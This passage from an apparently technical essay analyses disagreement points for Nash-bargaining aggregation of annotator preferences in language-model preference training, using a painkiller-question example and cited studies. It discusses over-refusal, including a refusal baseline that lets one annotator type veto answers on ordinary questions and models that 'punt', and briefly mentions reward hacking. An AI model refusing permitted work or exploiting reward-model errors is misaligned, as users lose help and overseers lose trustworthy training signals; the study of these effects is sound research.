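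A real model is unlikely to be exactly on the frontier, because some of its answers are wrong or badly written and improving them benefits everyone. The result also depends on whether the product is taken at each prompt or over all prompts. In the two-prompt example from the previous section, a reference policy that mixes both options evenly is on the frontier at each prompt, so maximizing the per-prompt product doesn't change it. Maximizing the product over all prompts, however, raises both types' totals from 6 to 10.

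A type that the reference policy serves badly can still gain, but not much. If the reference answers the painkiller question directly 90% of the time and refuses otherwise, d is (9.1, 0.5). Type 2 could gain at most 0.4 without making type 1 worse off. Maximizing the product guarantees type 2 at least half of that gain, and it gets exactly half, which brings its value to 0.7. It would have received 5 with the disagreement point at zero.

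Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, found such unequal starting points when they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Before any preference training, the supervised model was already worse at ranking the popular answer above another for two of the five countries. They trace this to the original model, which suggests that balanced demonstrations may not be enough to make the reference policy equally accurate across groups. Their method gives more weight during training to the groups that are doing worst. A product of gains over the reference would instead measure the disadvantaged groups' gains from their low starting points.

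### Resetting the baseline between rounds

Developers often train in rounds and may update the reference policy along the way. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses training with a periodically refreshed reference, in a setting without annotator types. If the developer also recomputes d from the latest model, the final result depends on the earlier rounds.

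This example starts again from the reference policy with 60% direct answers, 20% cautious ones and 20% refusals, but the first round removes only half of the refusals. The next table shows two policies that this round might produce. Neither makes any type worse off than it was under the original reference.

| Policy after round one | Values after round one | Final p, with d reset | Final p, with original d |
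|---|---|---|---|
| 65% D, 25% W, 10% R | (6.6, 3.0) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 61% D, 29% W, 10% R | (6.2, 3.4) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Resetting d preserves the advantage of whichever type gained in the first round, even if the gain came only from sampling noise or a reward-model error. It also makes losses permanent. If a faulty round lowers type 2's value from 3.0 to 2.0, the developer guarantees type 2 only 2.0 in the next round. With the original d, the developer can still see the shortfall and must correct it.

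*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) has groups bargain over each update to a model, with a disagreement point of zero, so each step's gains are measured from the model's current state. Requiring that no group lose at any step can stop training early. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such strict rules get stuck at conservative compromises. Their method lets an objective get worse temporarily if the others gain enough. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, it got an average score of 7.49 from a language-model judge, against 7.03 for a method that avoids conflicts between the objectives' gradients. It doesn't guarantee that each objective ends above its starting value. A fixed disagreement point d provides that guarantee for the final model without requiring every round to help every type.

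### Whether the reference is a real fallback

Type 2 annotators could object to this baseline. They never agreed to a model that answers directly 60% of the time. Whoever assembled the demonstrations made that decision, and the resulting utilities then serve as the minimums in the Nash product. Zhong and colleagues describe the zero of a party's utility as its worst outcome or the least it would accept. Type 2's baseline utility of 3.0 is neither, because its worst outcome has a utility of 0 and nobody asked what it would accept.

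The reply from bargaining theory is that people can't be expected to accept less than they would have without an agreement, however unfair that fallback may be. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), a paper on automated negotiation, requires that no stakeholder get less than their outside option, because stakeholders may reject a proposal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points to models of the bargaining process that also support Nash's solution. Some of these models include a chance at each step that talks break down, so the disagreement point is an outcome that can actually happen to the players.

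This reply is weak for most language models. If type 2 rejects the trained model, the developer is unlikely to release the reference policy and will probably release a model trained some other way, under which type 2 may do better or worse. The reply is much stronger when the developer is updating a deployed model and users would keep the old version if the update were cancelled. But then the baseline should be the old version, which usually isn't the supervised model because it has been through preference training too.

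The fallback could instead be what each type would achieve alone. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies a system that learns by trial and error which actions suit several groups. It sets each group's disagreement point to the best that group could do if the groups shared no information. Sharing information helps those groups, so there is a joint gain to divide. But on the painkiller prompt, where the annotator types have opposed preferences, each type alone would train a model that always gives its favourite answer. This would make d (10, 10), which no shared model can match.

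Rebalancing the demonstrations before computing d would answer the objection more directly. But because p = a + 0.3c in the example, choosing the balance of the demonstrations is nearly the same as choosing the final policy. A developer who does this should defend that balance on its merits and not present the result as a bargain among annotators.

### Other objectives that use a reference

Several published methods also bring in a reference when they balance groups or objectives, but they use it differently. The rule of Wang and colleagues is the most similar to a product of gains. With two rewards and reference values r₁ʳᵉᶠ and r₂ʳᵉᶠ, the score of a response is

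log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ).

Each σ is the probability that the response beats the reference value on one property. If the two judgments are independent, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats both. Subtracting the reference values removes the arbitrary constants, as it does in a Nash gain. It also changes the best policy, although Wang and colleagues found that subtracting a reference from a single reward without the log σ made no difference. They observe that the reference values act like weights, since a lower value for one property shifts the optimisation towards the other. Lowering dᵢ in a Nash product similarly disadvantages type i.

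But log σ is also defined for losses, so the rule permits them. With reference values of 6.2 and 3.0, the direct answer scores about −3.1, the refusal −5.3 and the cautious answer −6.2. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always answers directly, which gives type 2 nothing.

A win rate over the reference policy can also hide a loss to one type. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the equilibrium policy in Nash learning from human feedback wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model that gives one response. This guarantee applies to the population as a whole. If the two types are equally common, always giving the cautious answer is one such equilibrium for the painkiller prompt. That policy beats the reference policy about 53% of the time, while type 1's value falls from 6.2 to 0. Separate win rates for each type would reveal this loss, and a Nash product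 could use them with ½ as every type's disagreement value, since a policy scores ½ against itself. However, they would measure only how often a response is better, not by how much.

Ramesh and colleagues keep the groups separate. They minimize the largest of the groups' losses, where each loss depends on how much the model has raised the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, starting from the reference policy. In the logistic version, every group therefore starts with the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69. But the loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, not how much reward the group gains. A group that splits 60 to 40 on every pair can't get below 0.67, while a group that agrees 99% of the time can reach 0.06. Training may therefore concentrate on the less consistent group even when the model has little left to learn about it. The method also puts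 the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers.

Some methods subtract a baseline for each group without making it a disagreement point. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) subtracts the group's past mean reward and divides by its past standard deviation, so that groups with very high or very low pass rates don't lose influence on training. The objective is still an average, so if these statistics are held fixed, subtracting the mean doesn't change which policy is best, and only dividing by the standard deviation changes the groups' relative weights.

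Chidambaram and colleagues instead use each type's own best policy as the baseline. A type's regret is the value of that policy minus the value of the shared one, and they minimise the largest regret. Arbitrary constants in the rewards cancel here too. Without a KL penalty, the regrets in the painkiller example are 10(1 − p) and 10p, so p = 0.5 whatever the reference policy does. This avoids the status-quo objection but no longer guarantees that every type avoids a loss, since type 1 falls from 6.2 to 5. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards. Tripling type 2's rewards lowers p to 0.25, which favours type 2, whereas the max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues would then favour type 1.

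Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also compare the trained model with a better one, dividing the highest average utility available within a given KL distance of the reference policy by the trained model's average utility. The reference policy limits which models count as available, but its own utility does not enter the ratio. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends a bound on this ratio to every group on a predefined list, using a policy that can answer each group differently. Both papers need a fixed zero for utility because adding a constant to everyone's utilities changes the ratio. Gölz and colleagues set one by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1.

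## Using a refusal or another fixed reply as the baseline

A refusal is a more plausible fallback than the supervised reference policy, because few developers would return to that policy if the types rejected the trained model. If the types can't agree on an answer, the model declines to give one, and a developer can arrange that for a single prompt without withdrawing the model. Unlike the reference policy, a refusal also doesn't depend on the balance of the demonstrations.

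In the painkiller example, the refusal gives d = (1, 5), so p = (10 + 1 − 5)/20 = 0.3. Type 1 receives 3 and type 2 receives 7, each 2 more than from a refusal. With the same rewards, p was 0.5 when d was (0, 0) and 0.66 when d came from the reference policy. Type 2 does better here only because its annotators mind a refusal less. This is probably common, since people who want caution will often see a refusal as a cautious reply, so a refusal is a less neutral baseline than "the model says nothing" suggests.

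### Choosing the wording and scoring it

The developer writes a refusal, scores it at every prompt with every type's reward model, and uses the scores as dᵢ(x). Because the reply is fixed, one score per type and prompt is enough, and there is no sampling error. But any error in the reward model's score for that wording carries over to the disagreement point. Averaging the scores of ten paraphrases reduces this risk. The average is the expected score of a policy that picks a paraphrase at random, so the model could still achieve it. The spread of the scores shows how much they depend on the wording.

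It can matter a lot. The next table gives invented rewards for three refusals of the painkiller question.

| Refusal | Reward to type 1 | Reward to type 2 | Probability of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer that" | 1 | 5 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus advice to ask a pharmacist | 1 | 8 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus a rebuke for asking | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |

Adding a line about pharmacists halves the probability of a direct answer, even though the trained model never refuses in the three cases. A wording that both types rate one point higher would leave p at 0.3, because the formula uses only the difference between d₁ and d₂.

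Real annotators disagree about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. In a hand-labelled sample of the disagreements, 20% involved two different refusals, and only 5% involved a refusal and an answer that complied. When a language model judged such disputed pairs, refusals that urged the user to seek professional help beat refusals that did not 77% of the time, while refusals that flatly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to maximise a raw harmlessness reward increasingly told users to consult a doctor, a lawyer or a therapist. An automatic scorer may therefore overrate the pharmacist line.

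Different scorers also rank the same replies differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave five reward models and a GPT-4o judge the same prompts with five kinds of reply, from direct refusal to full compliance. On prompts that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever motive the user stated, and the others ranked it lower. When a harmless-looking prompt came with a malicious motive, most of the models switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusals. Replacing one reward model with another may therefore change the disagreement point substantially, even if both models rank ordinary answers similarly.

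The reward models did not match users' preferences either. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies while imagining a benign or a malicious motive. Among the replies that withheld something, people preferred "partial compliance", which gives general information without actionable detail and never openly refuses. It lowered their ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The reward models often ranked it last among the refusals.

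Partial compliance is a poor baseline on a contested prompt. A vague, general reply about painkillers is close to the cautious answer W, which type 2 wanted. If the types rate that reply at 0.5 and 9, using it as the baseline lowers the direct answer's probability to 0.075. People also disagree about whether such replies are refusals, and a fallback should at least be something that everyone recognises as declining. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators labelled a model's responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals. Any two of them agreed on about 90% to 95% of the responses, and the paper's examples of disputed responses are cases of partial compliance.

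*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a severity scale that a developer could use to write the variants. In order of increasing severity, its levels are no refusal, a soft refusal that offers a safe alternative, a plain "can't" or "won't", a refusal that cites policy, and a refusal that scolds the user or ends the conversation. The plain refusal, in the middle of the scale, adds the least content for the types to disagree about.

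The model also has to use the wording that the developer scored. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the reasons models gave for not complying were ethical, and that 23% of refusals came with no reason. GPT-4o refused without a reason 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. If the developer scores "I can't answer that" but the trained model explains why the request is wrong, d is based on a reply that users won't get. The developer can either train the model to give the scored reply or sample the model's own refusals and average their scores.

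### Raising one type's disagreement value

Type 2's advantage follows from a general property of Nash's solution. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) showed that when one party's disagreement value rises and nothing else changes, that party's outcome doesn't get worse. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also have this property.

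For the Nash product there is a short proof. Let d₁ rise to d₁′, and suppose that some policy still gives every type a gain. Write v for type 1's value at the old optimum and v′ for its value at the new one. If v is no higher than d₁′, then v′ must be larger, because the new optimum gives type 1 a gain. Otherwise, the old optimum has at least as large a product as the new one when d₁ applies, and the new optimum has at least as large a product as the old one when d₁′ applies. Multiplying these two inequalities cancels the other types' gains and leaves

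(v′ − d₁′)/(v′ − d₁) ≥ (v − d₁′)/(v − d₁).

The fraction (t − d₁′)/(t − d₁) increases with t, so v′ ≥ v.

In the painkiller example, each extra point a type gives the refusal raises that type's payoff under the final policy by half a point and lowers the other type's by the same amount. Annotators who understood this could overstate how much they like refusals.

With three or more types, raising one type's disagreement value can also benefit another type. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, discusses a stronger condition, also from Thomson, under which nobody else may gain when one party's disagreement value rises. The Nash solution does not satisfy it. Suppose a third type gives D and W the same rewards as type 1, and all three types rate the refusal at 0. The best policy then answers directly with probability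 2/3. If type 3 instead rates the refusal at 5, that probability rises to 0.79, and type 1's value rises from 6.7 to 7.9 although its own rewards haven't changed.

This makes it risky to compare wordings one type at a time. Suppose the developer swaps the wording rated (0, 0, 5) for one rated (1, 0, 0). Type 1 prefers the new refusal, but the probability of a direct answer falls to 0.68, and type 1 ends up with 6.8 instead of 7.9. Bossert regards large side effects on third parties as unfair, and his condition against them leads to the egalitarian solution. That solution equalises gains, so it needs the types' reward scales to be comparable, a requirement the Nash product was meant to avoid. It's simpler to recompute the best policy for each wording.

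### The veto

Now suppose type 2 rates the refusal at 9 and type 1 rates it at 2. The two types' ratings sum to 10 for any mixture of D and W and to 11 for the refusal, so no mixture is better than the refusal for both types. That leaves no mixture over which to maximise the per-prompt product, and the model refuses.

A program needs an explicit rule for when both types score below the refusal. With p = 0.15, each ends up half a point below it, but the product of the two differences is +0.25, which is higher than the refusal's product of zero. Code that adds logarithms would fail instead.

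The veto follows from individual rationality, which Bossert states as the condition that no party receives less than its disagreement value. This condition gives one type a great deal of power. Suppose a user asks for help forging a prescription. Type 1 rates helping at 10 and a refusal at 0, while type 2 rates helping at 0 and a refusal at 3. Helping has the higher total rating, 10 to 3. If the model maximises the Nash product with d = (0, 0), it helps half the time. With the refusal as the baseline, the model always refuses, because type 2 already has its favourite response and any chance of helping would leave type 2 worse off.

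Many developers want this for dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues mention "refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe" as a consistent policy that a developer might adopt where annotators disagree, but they warn that language-model judges penalise it. When they checked the WildBench benchmark, the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 disputes over whether to comply or refuse. A veto should therefore come with an evaluation that doesn't simply count refusals as losses.

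The veto is much harder to defend for ordinary contested questions, such as whether a tax is fair or how strictly to raise a child. The strength of the objection doesn't matter. If a type rates the refusal 0.01 above every answer, the model refuses, even if everyone else would gain a lot from an answer. The size of the type doesn't matter either, even if the developer weights the gains by population share, because the weights are exponents and no positive exponent turns a loss into a gain. Errors in the reward models also add up. If each of ten types has a 5% chance of wrongly rating the refusal highest on some prompt, and the errors are independent, the model wrongly refuses about 40% of such prompts.

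One way to weaken the veto is to set dᵢ slightly below the refusal's score, so that a tiny preference for refusal doesn't block an answer. But this would also allow some help with dangerous requests. If type 2's disagreement value for the forged prescription falls from 3 to 2.7, the model helps 5% of the time.

Penalising refusals in the reward has a similar effect. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages the score of an ordinary reward model with that of a GPT-5-mini judge that discourages refusals. Building such a penalty into each type's reward would lower the disagreement point too. If the types rate the refusal at 2 and 9, taking one point off both scores gives d = (1, 8), and the model now always answers, directly 15% of the time and cautiously otherwise. Type 2 gets 8.5, less than the 9 it originally gave the refusal. A developer may well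 want that on harmless prompts, but should know that the penalty removes the veto.

Taking the product over all prompts weakens the veto most, because a type can then lose at one prompt if it gains enough elsewhere. Pair the forged prescription with an equally common harmless question, which has an answer worth 6 to both types, where a refusal is worth 0. If the model answers the harmless question and helps with the forgery with probability q, the types' total gains are

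6 + 10q and 6 − 3q.

Their product is largest at q = 0.7. Type 2's gain on the harmless question offsets a loss of 2.1 on the dangerous one. With two harmless questions for every dangerous one, the model always helps with the forgery. Most prompts to a public chatbot are harmless, so a product over all prompts gives almost no protection against dangerous answers, even with a refusal as the baseline.

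For a listed set of dangerous subjects, a developer can use the refusal baseline with the per-prompt product or simply require a refusal. Requiring a refusal is more transparent and gives the same result wherever the veto applies. For other subjects, a refusal is a useful baseline only if it is clearly worse than a decent answer for every type. On political questions, another fixed reply may work better, such as one saying that people disagree and that the model won't take a side, provided that the types rate it about equally. If one side thinks that reply is a dodge and the other finds it sensible, the second side gets the same advantage that the refusal gave type 2.

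### An early experiment with reference replies

Wang and colleagues were early to put a canned refusal into the reward itself. They asked how to transform a Bradley–Terry reward before training on it, and defined a "good" response as one that people would prefer to a reference reply. They wanted the trained model to behave like the supervised model conditioned on giving a good response. Training with a KL penalty produces this behaviour if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, which is the log σ score from the previous section.

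When there are several properties, adding these scores favours responses that are good on all of them. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards have the same sum, so ordinary averaging rates the two responses equally. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced response scores clearly higher when the probabilities are multiplied.

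The transformation also limits the reward for being very good. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time and β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. With log σ the factor is about 1.01. Wang and colleagues expected this to reduce reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in the reward model, because raising an already high score would add little to the transformed reward.

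They fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters. For harmlessness alone, the reference replies were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they judged such replies inadequate and instead used the 85th percentile of rewards for responses sampled from the supervised model. A refusal is so unhelpful that almost any answer beats it, so good and mediocre answers would soon get nearly the same score.

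When combining the two rewards, Wang and colleagues took the reference values from the supervised model's responses, not from canned refusals. In one experiment, they drew up to 191 responses from that model and kept the best, with both references set at the median reward of the model's responses. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because the best weighted average of raw rewards had also given helpfulness slightly more weight, 0.6 against 0.4. The results are therefore evidence for a reference drawn from the supervised model, but provide little evidence about how a refusal performs when several rewards compete.

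They counted a response as a win if it beat the supervised model's median on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted average of raw rewards, both when picking the best sample and in reinforcement learning. The advantage appeared even when the trained model stayed close to the supervised one, and it grew as training moved the model further away. Because reward hacking is mild when the models are close, they attribute the advantage there to the requirement that a response be good on both properties. The models and the evaluator are small by present standards, and each property used the same reward for everyone, so the experiment doesn't involve annotator types.

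An ablation on helpfulness alone showed that the transformation needs both parts. Subtracting the reference had no effect without the log σ, and using log σ with a reference of zero at every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Wang and colleagues give the arbitrary constants as one reason. Another is that a reference set too low flattens the score before the response is good, while one set too high leaves it almost linear.

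A sum of log σ scores resembles the logarithm of a Nash product, but they differ both near the baseline and far above it. As a type's gain falls towards zero, log(gain) falls without limit, so a policy that leaves any type at its disagreement value can't be optimal if another policy gives every type a gain. The log σ score is only −0.69 at zero, and below zero each further unit of loss lowers it by at most one. Far above the baseline, the log σ score levels off, while log(gain) keeps rising slowly. At a gain of 5, a small improvement adds about 30 times as much to log(gain) as to the log σ score.

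The log σ score also applies to single responses, so a policy gains nothing by mixing them. With the refusal as the reference in the painkiller example, D scores about −5.0, W about −1.3 and the refusal about −1.4. Without a KL penalty, the best policy therefore always gives W, the cautious answer. Type 1 then receives 0, which is less than it gets from the refusal, whereas it receives 3 from the mixture that maximizes the Nash product.

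### Fixed thresholds in concave rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a threshold τ in place of a reference reply. In the version that worked best for them, a reward r becomes

log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and λ × (r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where λ, which they call β, sets the penalty for falling short. Above the threshold, this has the curve of a Nash logarithm moved one unit to the left. The move matters, because the slope at the threshold is now 1 instead of infinite. A shortfall costs λ per unit, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

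The next table applies the rule to both types in the painkiller example, using the refusal's rewards as thresholds, and includes the log σ scores for comparison.

| Score | D | W | Refusal | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log σ | −5.0 | −1.3 | −1.4 | W |
| Threshold rule, λ = 1 | −2.7 | 0.8 | 0 | W |
| Threshold rule, λ = 2 | −7.7 | −0.2 | 0 | Refusal |

Doubling the penalty changes the best response from the cautious answer to the refusal. A developer who uses such a rule has to choose both the threshold and the penalty for missing it, whereas with a Nash product they have to choose only the disagreement point.

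In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. With λ = 2 and τ = 0, a larger Gemma model acting as judge preferred the new model on harmlessness in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and on helpfulness in 52%. With λ = 1, the harmlessness figure rose to 88%, but most of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and the helpfulness figure fell to 7%. The researchers attributed this drop to "punting", in which the model evades the question.

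The direction of that result is surprising, since the larger penalty produces refusals in the table. The effect of λ presumably depends on where the learned rewards lie relative to the threshold, which the arbitrary constants also influence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that one threshold found by experiment is more principled and scales better than the prompt-specific references of Wang and colleagues. It certainly requires less computation, but a threshold of zero leaves the arbitrary constants in place. Scoring the same refusal at every prompt and using that score as τ would remove them. This would require one extra evaluation per prompt, and the threshold would then depend on the refusal's wording.

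## Using uniform outputs as the baseline

The reference policy reflects the balance of its demonstrations, and a refusal favours whichever type minds it least. A developer who wants to favour nobody could instead measure gains relative to an output chosen uniformly at random, but this baseline depends on which outputs count as possible. If any string of tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) counts, the baseline is gibberish. If only responses on a list of candidates count, the baseline changes with the list. If only each type's favourite response counts, the baseline is what social choice theorists call random dictatorship.

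### Random strings of tokens

A uniform distribution over text needs a maximum length, because infinitely many strings can't all be equally likely. The developer sets a limit, generates a few hundred strings of random tokens, scores them with each type's reward model, and averages the scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 20, there are about 10^94 strings, and almost every sample is gibberish.

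*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten open-source reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on every possible one-token response to a prompt. It stopped at one token because the number of possible responses grows too fast with length for an exhaustive search. A uniform baseline requires only the average score, which sampling can estimate, but the scores being averaged mean little. Annotators compared readable responses with each other, so their choices don't determine how far below a readable answer a random string should score, and each reward model has to extrapolate.

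In the painkiller example, suppose both types' reward models score random strings at −20. The trained model then answers directly with probability p = 0.5. If type 2's model scores random strings at −30 instead, p rises to 1, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. This baseline amounts to an arbitrary low constant for each type, and retraining a reward model can change it.

Asking annotators to compare gibberish with real answers doesn't help much in setting the disagreement value. If they always choose the real answer, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best estimate of the utility gap between the two. Otherwise, the estimated gap depends on how often they choose gibberish by mistake. Other things equal, the type with more careful annotators would get a lower disagreement value, and so a worse bargaining outcome.

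### A list of candidate responses

Restricting the uniform baseline to a list of sensible candidates keeps gibberish out of it. The developer writes or samples several responses to each prompt x, and dᵢ(x) is type i's average score for them. For the list D, W, R, this gives d = (3.67, 5) and p = (10 + 3.67 − 5)/20 = 0.43.

A uniform baseline is attractive because nobody has to say which candidate output deserves more weight. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) uses a uniform disagreement point when people bargain over who gets which item. The items exist before the bargaining starts, so it is clear what to be uniform over, although even there people can gain by misreporting their preferences and may envy someone else's share. With a language model, someone has to choose which possible responses to a prompt to include, and also sets, often by accident, how many versions of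 each there are.

| List | d | Probability of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| D, W, R | (3.67, 5) | 0.43 |
| The same, plus a paraphrase of R | (3, 5) | 0.40 |
| The same, plus a paraphrase of D | (5.25, 3.75) | 0.58 |
| The same, plus a paraphrase of W | (2.75, 6.25) | 0.33 |

All four lists contain the same three answers. Picking at random from a list is a policy, so the same algebra applies as for the reference policy, and p = a + 0.3c, where a is the share of direct answers on the list and c is the share of refusals. If the developer samples the candidates from the reference policy and keeps the repeats, the average over the list estimates the reference policy's value.

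Voting theorists call near-identical options "clones", and many think that adding a clone shouldn't change the result of a vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that generated responses contain many clones because a model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings depends as much on sampling and filtering as on anyone's preferences.

Clones can distort the learned rewards too. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes any learned reward. They prove that the standard method, which fits one reward function to all annotators' comparisons, isn't robust. In a simulated case study, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance had the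 highest average reward on the original data, but art overtook it when the dataset included near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

Fitting a separate reward to each type should remove much of that distortion. When all the comparisons come from a single Bradley–Terry reward, the fitted reward approaches the true one as the data grow, whichever responses are on the list. More data doesn't correct the uniform baseline in the same way. In the painkiller example, the rewards are already exact, and the paraphrase still changes p.

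### Merging or weighting near-duplicates

The simplest remedy is to group the candidates by meaning, average the scores within each group, and then average across groups. The refusal and its paraphrase now share a third of the weight, so d returns to (3.67, 5). Procaccia and colleagues suggest similar clustering for reward learning, where another advantage is that each cluster appears in more comparisons than a single response would.

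But replies can reasonably be grouped by meaning in more than one way. If a developer separates replies that answer the question from those that don't, the refusal gets half the weight, D and W get a quarter each, and p = 0.40. If the developer instead separates replies that urge caution from those that don't, D gets half the weight and p = 0.58. The principle of indifference in probability theory has the same weakness, since assigning equal probabilities to all cases gives different results when the cases are divided differently.

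Weighting responses is an alternative to dividing them into sharp groups. Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in a space of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. In their two-dimensional illustration, responses at three corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of the third response, a tenth of a side length away. The first two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. These changes shrink as the copy gets closer to the original. When they used these weights in the reward-fitting step, the average rewards for the three Paris topics were roughly the same with and without clones.

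A developer could compute the baseline as an average using the same weights, although these were designed for fitting rewards. The weights are larger for isolated responses, so a garbled candidate that is unlike any sensible response could get more weight than any real answer. The developer should remove such candidates before averaging.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) describes a way to weight social posts without measuring the surrounding space. The method links posts within a given radius of each other, lets linked posts share influence, and averages the weights over radii up to a chosen maximum. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) finds that reasonable requirements for such weights can conflict, so that two points that nearly coincide get very different weights. This is not a serious problem for a baseline, because near-identical responses should have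 near-identical rewards, and the baseline then depends mainly on their combined weight.

All these methods need a measure of distance. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues holds only relative to the chosen embedding, metric and space, so the developer has to decide when two responses count as close. If the embedding places the cautious answer near the refusal, the direct answer gets about half the weight, as it did when the groups were based on caution. The choice isn't neutral, but it is explicit, which makes it easier to defend than weights that depend on how many paraphrases each answer happens to have.

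### Each type's favourite response

Random dictatorship is uniform over types instead of responses. The developer finds the response yⱼ* that each type j likes best, and type i's disagreement value is its average reward over all n favourites:

dᵢ(x) = (rᵢ(x,y₁*) + … + rᵢ(x,yₙ*))/n.

In the painkiller example the favourites are D and W, so d = (5, 5). This point is already on the Pareto frontier, so no policy gives both types a gain, and the result is the baseline itself, with p = 0.5. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) proves more generally that when people's ideal points lie at the two ends of a line, Nash bargaining returns the disagreement outcome, wherever on the line it lies.

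Paraphrasing the refusal doesn't change d, because the refusal is nobody's favourite. An exact copy of D doesn't change it either, because the copy has the same rewards. A near-copy changes d only slightly, as long as each type has a clear favourite. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones, however close, can change the result of another randomised rule, the maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that no alternative beats on average in majority comparisons.

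Random dictatorship also ignores bad responses that nobody would choose. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) argue that such options shouldn't affect a decision. They model a person's moral uncertainty as bargaining between rival theories. In one example, a grant-maker considers three proposals that two equally credible theories value at (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9). Adding a fourth proposal, worth (−50, 0), moves the average over the list from (15, 6.3) to (−1.25, 4.75). With that average as the disagreement point, the Nash solution changes from a 15% chance of the second proposal and an 85% chance of the third to the third for certain. The random-dictator point is (15, 5) with or without the fourth proposal.

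### Random dictatorship in bargaining theory

Bargaining theorists have used random dictatorship both as a decision rule and as a threat in case talks fail. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, considers two players who, like annotator types, have no definite disagreement point. When random dictatorship is used as a decision rule and people's losses are distances from their ideal points, the expected total loss is at most twice the smallest possible. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) repeats the short proof, which uses the fact that the direct distance between two people's ideal points is never longer than the distance through the best compromise. The paper adds that the rule does badly when there is a clear compromise, because the chosen person ignores it.

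That objection is weaker when random dictatorship is only the disagreement point, because maximizing the Nash product can then move everyone to the compromise. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give each moral theory a "lottery ticket", a chance of deciding equal to one's credence in the theory. In their example, floods threaten giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Saving all the giraffes is worth 10 to each of two theories, while saving all the canaries is worth 20 to the first and 5 to the second. A coin toss between these favourites is worth 15 to the first and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither shaft saves some of each animal and is worth 16 and 8, so it is better than the coin toss on both theories, and it is the Nash solution.

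Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list random dictatorship as a candidate disagreement point, alongside the worst available values and "doing nothing", and find none of them uniquely compelling. They also prove that when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, the Nash solution with the worst values as the disagreement point is the random-dictator point. This is why p is 0.5 in the painkiller example whether d is (0, 0) or (5, 5).

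With several prompts, the types can sometimes do better than the lottery by trading, as in the earlier two-prompt example. The result therefore depends on whether the developer takes the product per prompt or over all prompts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sort of dependence against the bargaining approach, and in their draft they tentatively prefer a method that maximises expected value across theories. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which method is better.

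### What random dictatorship costs

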